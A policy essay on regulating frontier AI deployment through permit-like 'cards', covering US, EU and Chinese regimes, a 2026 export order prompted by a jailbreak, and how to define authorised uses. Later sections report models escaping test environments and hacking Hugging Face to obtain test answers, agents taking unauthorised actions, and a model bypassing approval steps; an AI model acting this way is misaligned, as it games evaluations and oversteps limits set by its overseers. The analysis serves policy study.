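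SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable. A large developer must follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the developer can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. The FAA avoids this problem by refusing to let manufacturers write binding rules.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives an example of how much a change of wording can matter. One of Anthropic's thresholds had covered AI that could "significantly help" people seeking to make new weapons, and the company rewrote it to cover AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models might significantly help such people but did not meet the new threshold. There may have been good reasons to replace the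 old wording, which was vague, but under a card the developer would have had to persuade a regulator before changing it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents sooner than California requires, and file a statement about themselves with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The agreed amendments removed that ban, which was the closest either state's law had come to setting a condition on release.

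### Registration in China

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, runs a filing system for generative AI services under rules that took effect in August 2023. It covers services that are open to the public in mainland China and could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots. The company submits a safety self-assessment, its user agreement, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Provincial officials examine the service before the national office accepts the filing. This is formally a filing rather than a licence, but a company needs it before it can lawfully open the service. The regulator had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024.

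*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document of February 2024, set the pass marks. The company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it should answer. A national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025.

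The two refusal tests work well as a pair because a model cannot pass both by refusing everything. A card could pair tests for Model X in the same way, using one sample of dangerous requests and another of ordinary medical and scientific questions. Neither the EU Code nor the two American laws set pass marks of this kind.

The subject matter of the Chinese tests is less transferable. The 31 risks they list start with political content, such as material that threatens state power or socialist values, and also include discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of other people's rights. Testing a chatbot's answers also reveals little about what an agent will do with a browser and a password. The rules don't cover companies that use a model only internally.

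### Where the gaps are

The table compares the main fields of a card with what these documents contain. The California and New York laws share a column because their requirements are so similar.

| Field | Company system card | EU Model Report | California and New York documents | Chinese filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The developer | The developer | The developer | The company offering the service |
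| Who reads it | The public | The AI Office, with a public summary in some cases | The public; state agencies receive some filings | Provincial and national regulators |
| Permitted use | The developer's own restrictions | Expected use, and the conditions that would undermine the safety argument | Intended uses and general restrictions | A named public service, with limits on content |
| Shutdown | At the developer's discretion | The Code calls for restriction, withdrawal or recall if risks become unacceptable | A plan for responding to critical incidents | The company must stop illegal output; the regulator can suspend the service |
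| Monitoring | At the developer's discretion | Monitoring after release, and access for outside evaluators | In California, regular summaries of risks from internal use | Continuous checks on what users enter |
| Site security | At the developer's discretion | Protection against attackers whom the developer names | Protection of unreleased weights | Separation of the computers for training and for serving |
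| Grants permission? | No | No | No | In practice, yes, for public services |

The EU report has the best contents and the Chinese filing has the strongest legal effect, and a card would need both. It would also need four things that none of these regimes requires: a maximum number of agents, a list of the tools that agents may use, approval tied to named data centres, and a limit on how many minutes a company has to stop a model in an emergency. The developer of Model X could describe all of these voluntarily, but it could then change them without breaking a permit.

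Unlike reactor specifications, none of the AI documents sets an action and a deadline for each failed safeguard. They mostly require a company to have a plan. Bills before Congress would give the federal government a larger role. In June 2026, the government restricted two released models by directive rather than under a standing permit system.

### How reliable are documents that developers write?

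A regulator would rely heavily on the developer's evidence, so the quality of existing documents matters. The largest early study, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It examined cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. About 74 per cent of the cards had a section on training, but only 17 per cent covered limitations and 15 per cent covered evaluation, two of the subjects a regulator would most want to read about. Many of the models came from individuals or small teams, who had fewer resources and less accountability than a frontier company.

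The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades large companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. In the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues gave 13 companies an average score of 41, compared with 58 in the 2024 edition. They also revised the indicators and changed the group of companies, so the fall is not an exact measure of a decline in openness. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM's result shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although IBM does not compete to build the most capable models.

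The index measures how much a company discloses. Checking whether a disclosure is accurate requires access to the evidence behind it, which the research nonprofit METR had at Anthropic in 2026.

The disagreement concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company's policy sets a threshold for this, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains its two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects that its models' capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. The second is that AI, rather than extra computing power, is plausibly the cause.

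In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Readers of the public version would have had little idea how close the company was to its own threshold.

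In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but disagreed about the threshold, which it thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed already. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff involved judged that the models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra also quotes an early November securities filing in which Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

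METR acknowledged that much of the evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so an honest developer could have reached the lower estimate in August. METR could identify the problem only because Anthropic let it see confidential data, and this matters more for the design of a card.

The public still cannot check METR's reasoning in full, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

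An earlier review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, took place on weaker terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but a regulator could not base a permit on a review that the applicant had the power to suppress. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not asked for one.

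Salvador's regulator would avoid much of this difficulty if its full access to the model also covered the developer's internal estimates. It could keep trade secrets confidential and still publish its own finding on whether the developer had crossed a threshold.

### The White House Accord

The newest American arrangement asks companies to pay for outside scrutiny. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of Musk's SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

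- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), and that prevent it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

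The accord is voluntary. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin compares it with the agreements that the US government negotiates with companies over foreign investment. Martin used to help run the committee responsible for those agreements, which by law must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In the accord, the signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, although they promise that they "will" meet regularly and work on standards. Trump called the deal "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it.

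The companies have since agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The wording on board committees is softer, as each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

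These commitments could make a later permit system easier to run, since auditors would already know the companies and their controls. But the commitments do not limit what a company may deploy. The developer of Model X could sign the accord, hire an auditor on time and double its number of agents the next day. It would not have to wait for the auditor's findings because, as Stan points out, the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

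## What happened when the US government restricted two released models in 2026?

The September accord was voluntary, but the government had already shown that it could take a model off the market. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using them. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it cut off everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. While it was in force, the order was close to a deployment card, because it set a government condition on the use of named models.

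### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, like the later 5.1 versions, were one model with different safeguards, and only Fable was sold to the public. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had also told officials about the release several times and heard no objection.

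The dispute began with a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found one that led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a White House call about something else, and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

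Accounts of the next day conflict. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no details. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and that Amodei refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow.

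The formal order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for a breach. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to both models, although Anthropic's other models kept running.

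Lutnick did state a risk. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, reports that the letter referred to military-intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. But Lutnick gave no facts showing why these two models created that risk, and Anthropic had to infer that the jailbreak was the cause.

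### The legal authority

Lutnick relied on two provisions, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the Commerce Department inform a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach foreign military intelligence. Export lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

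The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

These rules fit a hosted model badly because its users receive answers, never the weights. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote access to software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still called the legal framework plausible on its face, and found the case strongest for controlling the weights themselves. *Is Access to Fable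 an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay written after the letter became public, was more doubtful. It considers the department's likely reply, that a foreign laboratory could copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, but finds little support for this in the existing rules.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Whatever the merits of that case, a deployment card would need a law that expressly covers running a model for users, whether or not anything crosses a border.

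### How access came back

After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 again to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), and Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline.

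The third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models. In Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the law firm lists the three undertakings from Anthropic that Lutnick recorded:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

Anthropic published a longer list of promises that day in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It promised to give the government early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. Spencer Fane notes that the specific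 terms behind the letter have not been disclosed, so outsiders cannot tell which of these promises, if any, Anthropic must keep to avoid a new order.

Anthropic also changed the product. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and Anthropic passed these to an older model. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

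### The request to OpenAI

While Fable was offline, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began the release on 26 June with about 20 partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

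OpenAI could easily carry out this request because it only had to admit a short list of named customers to a product that nobody was using yet, so no one lost a service. But OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) to making the arrangement permanent, because it kept the model from developers, businesses and people who defend computer systems. Neither OpenAI nor the government published criteria for choosing the customers.

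It is debatable how voluntary the arrangement was. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models, but expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. However, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", as S&P Global (2026) reports. Developers had seen Anthropic lose its two newest products in one evening, so they would have found a request hard to refuse.

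### The directive read as a deployment card

Judged as a deployment card, the directive of 12 June fails first because the holder, Anthropic, could not carry out its condition. Anthropic did not know its users' citizenship or residence status and could not find out in an evening. It therefore shut off every user in less than five hours, although Lutnick's letter had ordered a restriction on only some of them. Anthropic had a chokepoint, because it controlled access to the models, but it lacked the information to separate one user from another. The R Street Institute, a think tank, puts the limit elsewhere, arguing that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints.

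The second letter was much easier to comply with, because Anthropic only had to check an organisation's name against a list and could ignore its employees' nationality. Before issuing a card, a regulator should check how easily the developer could comply with each clause. Suppose the card for Model X confined its 10,000 agents to customers in the United States. If the developer had never verified where its customers were, it could comply only by stopping all the agents. The regulator could first ask the developer to demonstrate the restriction on a sample of accounts, or give it several months to build the checks. Identity checks would also reduce customers' privacy, which the regulator should consider before choosing such a condition.

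The condition also matched the risk poorly. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy, but the order as written would not have restricted the American's access. It would have cut off users in allied countries, including British hospitals that the member of parliament Al Carns said had been using Fable 5. Rozenshtein warned that control over the weights might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

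A different concern, access by China, may have prompted the order. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reported suspicions that a Chinese group had gained access. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised this in their talks. If access by China was the main concern, a list of approved customers for Mythos would have addressed it more directly than a ban on foreigners using Fable.

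The published evidence on the jailbreak supports Anthropic's position. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter against the restrictions. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's own AI centre found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. Officials maintained that the bypass exposed dangerous capabilities and that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos. A bypass of the most capable model's safeguards might deserve a stronger response than the same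 bypass in a weaker model, but the government has not published analysis to support this.

Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak had to be. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find narrow ones. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has since begun drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how much an attacker gains beyond what existing tools offer;
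- how many kinds of attack the technique helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
- how easily other people can obtain it.

A card could specify a response for each grade on such a scale. The holder might have to repair a minor bypass within a set time and suspend the affected service after a severe one. Such a card would have left officials and the company with less to argue about on 12 June.

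The directive offered little chance to contest it. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence, but applying for one does not challenge the reasons for the order. Anthropic wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. In Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked the department whether it had given the developer the facts and an opportunity to fix the problem. They also asked whether it had followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies. Customers received no notice, although some had built products on the models.

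The return of Mythos to selected organisations showed that partial service was possible. Fable might also have stayed available for work unrelated to security. Anthropic was already sending some blocked requests to an older model, and its eventual fix extended that method. The new classifier took time to train, but a cruder block on all security work might have been ready sooner. An order limited to the risky task would have left most ordinary users with a working model.

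The directive also did not specify what would end it. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026) reports that it was to remain in force until a later letter revised or rescinded it. Sacks suggested that fixing the jailbreak would be enough. Press accounts, however, reported that officials demanded safeguards nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible for any current model. The letter of 30 June left similar uncertainty, because the department can consider reimposing the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that Lutnick said in September that the administration trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked". A company cannot check whether it is complying when the test is an official's trust rather than a written condition.

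### The case for speed and the case for a process

The government's best argument is that a dangerous model can do harm while officials consult. Fable 5 was already in public use, and if the bypass had been as serious as officials believed, even a week's delay could have given attackers time to exploit it. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that an "is informed" letter did not need the interagency review required for a licence application. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* quotes an unnamed White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a prompt fix or a pause by Anthropic would have prevented the episode.

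Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe deployment, but wanted Congress to create that power through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt almost all new releases if officials applied that standard to every company. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but five senators later made a similar one. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), they accepted that the administration might have been responding to real security concerns, but warned that unpredictable restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models. They asked for notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines for decisions, standards for emergency action and a route of appeal.

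The two positions can be reconciled. Speed mattered most in the first few hours, and the government could have acted quickly by issuing a temporary order before the facts were settled. The need for speed does not explain why the order had no end date, or why the government published no reasons in the 18 days that followed.

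## How should the card define authorised uses?

Anthropic could not carry out the directive of 12 June as written because it did not know which of its users were foreign nationals. A card that lists authorised uses could fail in the same way. A drug label can name each approved use because there are only a few, but nobody can list everything that people do with a general-purpose model. Model X handles about 70,000 conversations a minute, which might include questions about a tax form, a rash, a wedding speech and a broken website.

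A regulator can define authorised uses by the purpose of a request, by who is using the model and through which product, or by what the model can do on the user's behalf. Companies already combine all three, but each has weaknesses.

### Purpose

A clause based on purpose might permit coding and medical advice but forbid weapons research. The public can understand such a clause, and it fits the available evidence, since developers usually test models subject by subject. If Model X did well on medical questions and badly on legal ones, the regulator could approve it for medical advice but not for legal advice.

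However, the purpose of a request is seldom clear from its wording. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of useful research that looks dangerous. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

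Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. In August it retrained the classifier that screens them, which cut the number blocked by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 could then answer many more everyday health questions and help doctors with clinical tasks. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so professional drug researchers could not rely on it.

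Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but the announcement includes no figure for those it missed. A regulator would need that figure as well as the 85 per cent. If a card simply banned weapons research, the engineers who trained the classifier would decide which requests the ban covered. The card should instead set one maximum rate for harmful requests allowed and another for harmless requests blocked, both measured on test questions that the developer has not seen.

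### Users and channels

Limits on who may use the model are easier to enforce because the developer can check who a customer is before the first request arrives. The main groups of users are the developer's own staff, vetted partners, the public, and people who download the weights.

Mythos and Fable are the clearest working example. Anthropic gave the first Mythos model to about 50 partners in April 2026 and in June announced an expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The public got Fable 5, and when its classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user was told. The classifiers also flagged distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.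 Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions involved a switch to the older model.

The company also planned to lift safeguards one field at a time. Selected biologists would get the model without its biology restrictions but with its cybersecurity restrictions still in place. By September there were two application routes, one for security work and one for the life sciences, although Anthropic at first limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations (*Made with Fable 5.1*). Both routes have since expanded, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Customers can also benefit from the stronger model without open-ended access to it by using Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.1, scans their code and suggests repairs for a person to review.

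A card could copy much of this arrangement, with two additions. Fable passes some requests to a second model, so its card would have to name that model, and the regulator would have to approve it for those requests. The card should also require the developer to tell users when a restriction has changed their answer. At launch, Anthropic handled some requests about AI development differently from those on biology, and Fable 5 could give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Secrecy may make a restriction harder to evade, but it also leaves honest users relying on bad answers and could mislead the regulator's testers.

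Vetting can confirm that a customer is a bank, but not what each of the bank's employees will ask. It also shuts out legitimate users who have not applied. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. The company's security team tried to use a commercial laboratory's model in its defence, but the model's cybersecurity restrictions interfered, according to Fortune (2026). The team turned to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack, later added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users. A card could require the developer to offer emergency verification within hours to organisations under attack.

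### Tools, money and time

The card can also define authorised uses by what the model is able to do. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points out that a capable model still needs permissions and resources before it can affect the outside world. For Model X's agents, the card could specify which tools they may use, which websites they may reach, how much they may spend and how long they may run before a person must approve further work. A driverless car's operational design domain similarly limits the streets and weather in which it may drive.

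An inspector can test limits like these. If agents may not send email, for example, the inspector can ask one to send an email and check whether a message leaves the system. The developer also doesn't have to guess why a customer wants something.

The limits need careful wording because some tools allow many different actions. With a web browser and a saved password, an agent can shop, publish, move money or delete files, so permission to use a browser barely limits what it may do. If each of Model X's 10,000 agents could spend $50, together they could spend $500,000, so the card would also need to limit their total spending. Software outside the model has to enforce the limits. Anthropic found in tests that Mythos 5.1 could still sometimes bypass approval steps.

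Limiting a model's tools does not stop it from providing harmful information. A model with no internet access can still explain how to make a poison, which the user can then make. Tool limits are also harder to enforce when other businesses connect Model X to their own software, because the developer may see only the text exchanged and not the machine it controls. The card could require the developer to impose the same limits on those businesses by contract and cut off any that ignore them.

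### Lists of permitted and prohibited uses

Early proposals tied the rules to how dangerous a whole model was. In 2023, a group of researchers who favoured regulating frontier AI suggested four levels:

| Assessed risk | Their example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | No extra restrictions from frontier AI regulation |
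| No severe risk found, but significant uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person but has no new insights | Limits on giving the weights to high-risk parties, and close monitoring for a period such as 12 months |
| Some severe risks, but also safe uses | An assistant that can help create vaccines and, without safeguards, predict which pathogens could evade them | Identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning, restrictions on applications, and strict monitoring |
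| Severe risks that the developer cannot reduce with enough confidence | An assistant that can design a new pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No deployment; protect the model from theft and consider deleting it |

The scheme is now mainly of historical interest, but Fable and Mythos fit its third level well. Anthropic believes that Fable 5's underlying abilities could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it sells the model with safeguards because most uses are safe. The scheme had no way to give one model several sets of permissions.

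For models at the third level, the researchers suggested either banning certain uses or allowing only beneficial ones. Salvador later chose to ban every unlisted use, which guards against unforeseen dangers but can block harmless uses.

Salvador's rule works well for products, types of customer and tools, because there are few of them and the developer adds each one deliberately, so it can ask the regulator first. The rule works badly for conversation topics, because no regulator could approve every topic in advance and the developer cannot control every answer. If one conversation in a million got past the safeguards, Model X would have 100 such conversations a day, and each would be an illegal deployment under a strict reading of the rule.

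The card should therefore use one list for what it permits and another for what it prohibits. It would permit only the products, customers and tools it names. Within an approved product, users could discuss anything except a short list of prohibited subjects. The developer would violate the card if it launched an unlisted product or exceeded the agreed error rate for a prohibited subject, but not each time someone tricked the model into discussing one.

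### One permission written three ways

Suppose a user uploads the code of a hospital's appointment system, claims to maintain it, and asks Model X to find its security weaknesses. The hospital needs to know about them, and so would a criminal who had stolen the code. The regulator could write the permission in any of these forms:

- **By purpose:** "The holder may provide Model X for finding weaknesses in software that the user owns or has permission to test."
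- **By user and channel:** "The holder may provide security analysis only to organisations whose identity and security work it has verified."
- **By what the model may do:** "Model X may read uploaded code and run it in a sealed environment. It may not connect to any other computer."

The purpose clause describes the right outcome, but the developer can't know whether the user is telling the truth. The developer could demand proof of ownership, but a small contractor might struggle to provide it because most software includes parts that other people wrote.

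Anthropic has moved this boundary. In June, it classed requests to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous, because they could be defensive, and blocked them on Fable 5. By September, it allowed Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities but not to write code to exploit them. Fable 5.1 still passed some related tasks to an Opus model, including simulated attacks on a system and searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches its users. The rule on compiled programs is probably a rough test of purpose, because a program's owner usually has the original code and an attacker often does not.

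Under the user clause, the model helps only people with verified accounts. The hospital's security team gets help, but an honest contractor with an ordinary account is refused. The criminal is also refused, unless they have stolen a verified account or work for a verified organisation. This clause is easy to enforce, but it excludes many of the people who look after small systems.

The tool clause lets anyone use Model X to examine the code but keeps it away from the hospital's live computers. The criminal still gets a list of weaknesses, but would have to carry out the attack without Model X.

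Combining the three approaches works better than using any one alone. Anyone could ask Model X to examine uploaded code in the sealed environment and suggest repairs. Only verified organisations could ask for a working demonstration of an attack, and the model could not connect to outside systems in either case. This would give the contractor useful help while limiting what the criminal could get.

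To judge whether that remaining risk is acceptable, the regulator should compare what the criminal could find with and without Model X. The 2023 proposal recommended this comparison, and Anthropic made a similar one when it showed that weaker models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. If Model X could find weaknesses that no other available model could, the regulator should restrict the search for them to verified organisations as well.

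### Internal use and testing

These permissions are based on the assumption that the risk begins when customers get access, but the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and it had left off the filters that its public products use to see the models' full ability. The models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. According to OpenAI (2026), they included GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had begun releasing in June, and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release.

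The day before OpenAI explained the breach, it described a separate incident in which an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a website for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests, Fortune (2026) reports. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a fictional security exercise 122 times with agents based on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found 19 unauthorised actions across 10 runs, according to Euronext. Anthropic's agent took 17 of them.

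Companies also use models internally for ordinary work, sometimes long before release. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Staff may use a new model to write code or help train its successor, and either use could give the new model access to valuable systems. *Certified Safe* puts unauthorised deployment, including internal use, first among five challenges for the scheme.

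It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that escapes from a laboratory test into the real world (MLex, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development on models before they reach the market or enter service, but it does not exempt tests in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" for such escapes. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the law, says it would need updating if the exemption did cover them. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would judge each case separately. Lagodinsky replied that this was not enough for legal certainty.

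Pistillo concluded before the breach that the Act arguably covers internal use. A model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and the definition of putting into service includes the developer's "own use in the Union". The Act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, but Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly. Testing before internal use begins would probably still fall outside the Act.

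On that reading, OpenAI's prototype has a better claim to the testing exemption than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already reaching customers. The words "in the Union" also make it unclear how the Act treats tests run in the United States, although Pistillo also considers arguments based on where people use a system's output. Lawyers were still contesting the Act's reach in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations of both companies could open in December.

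The law behind a deployment card should state in advance that internal use counts as deployment. The card for Model X would then list the developer's staff as a group of users, with their own permitted tools. It would need a separate entry for tests that remove the safeguards. Banning those tests would be a mistake, because a regulator cannot judge how much the safeguards matter without knowing what the model can do when they are off.

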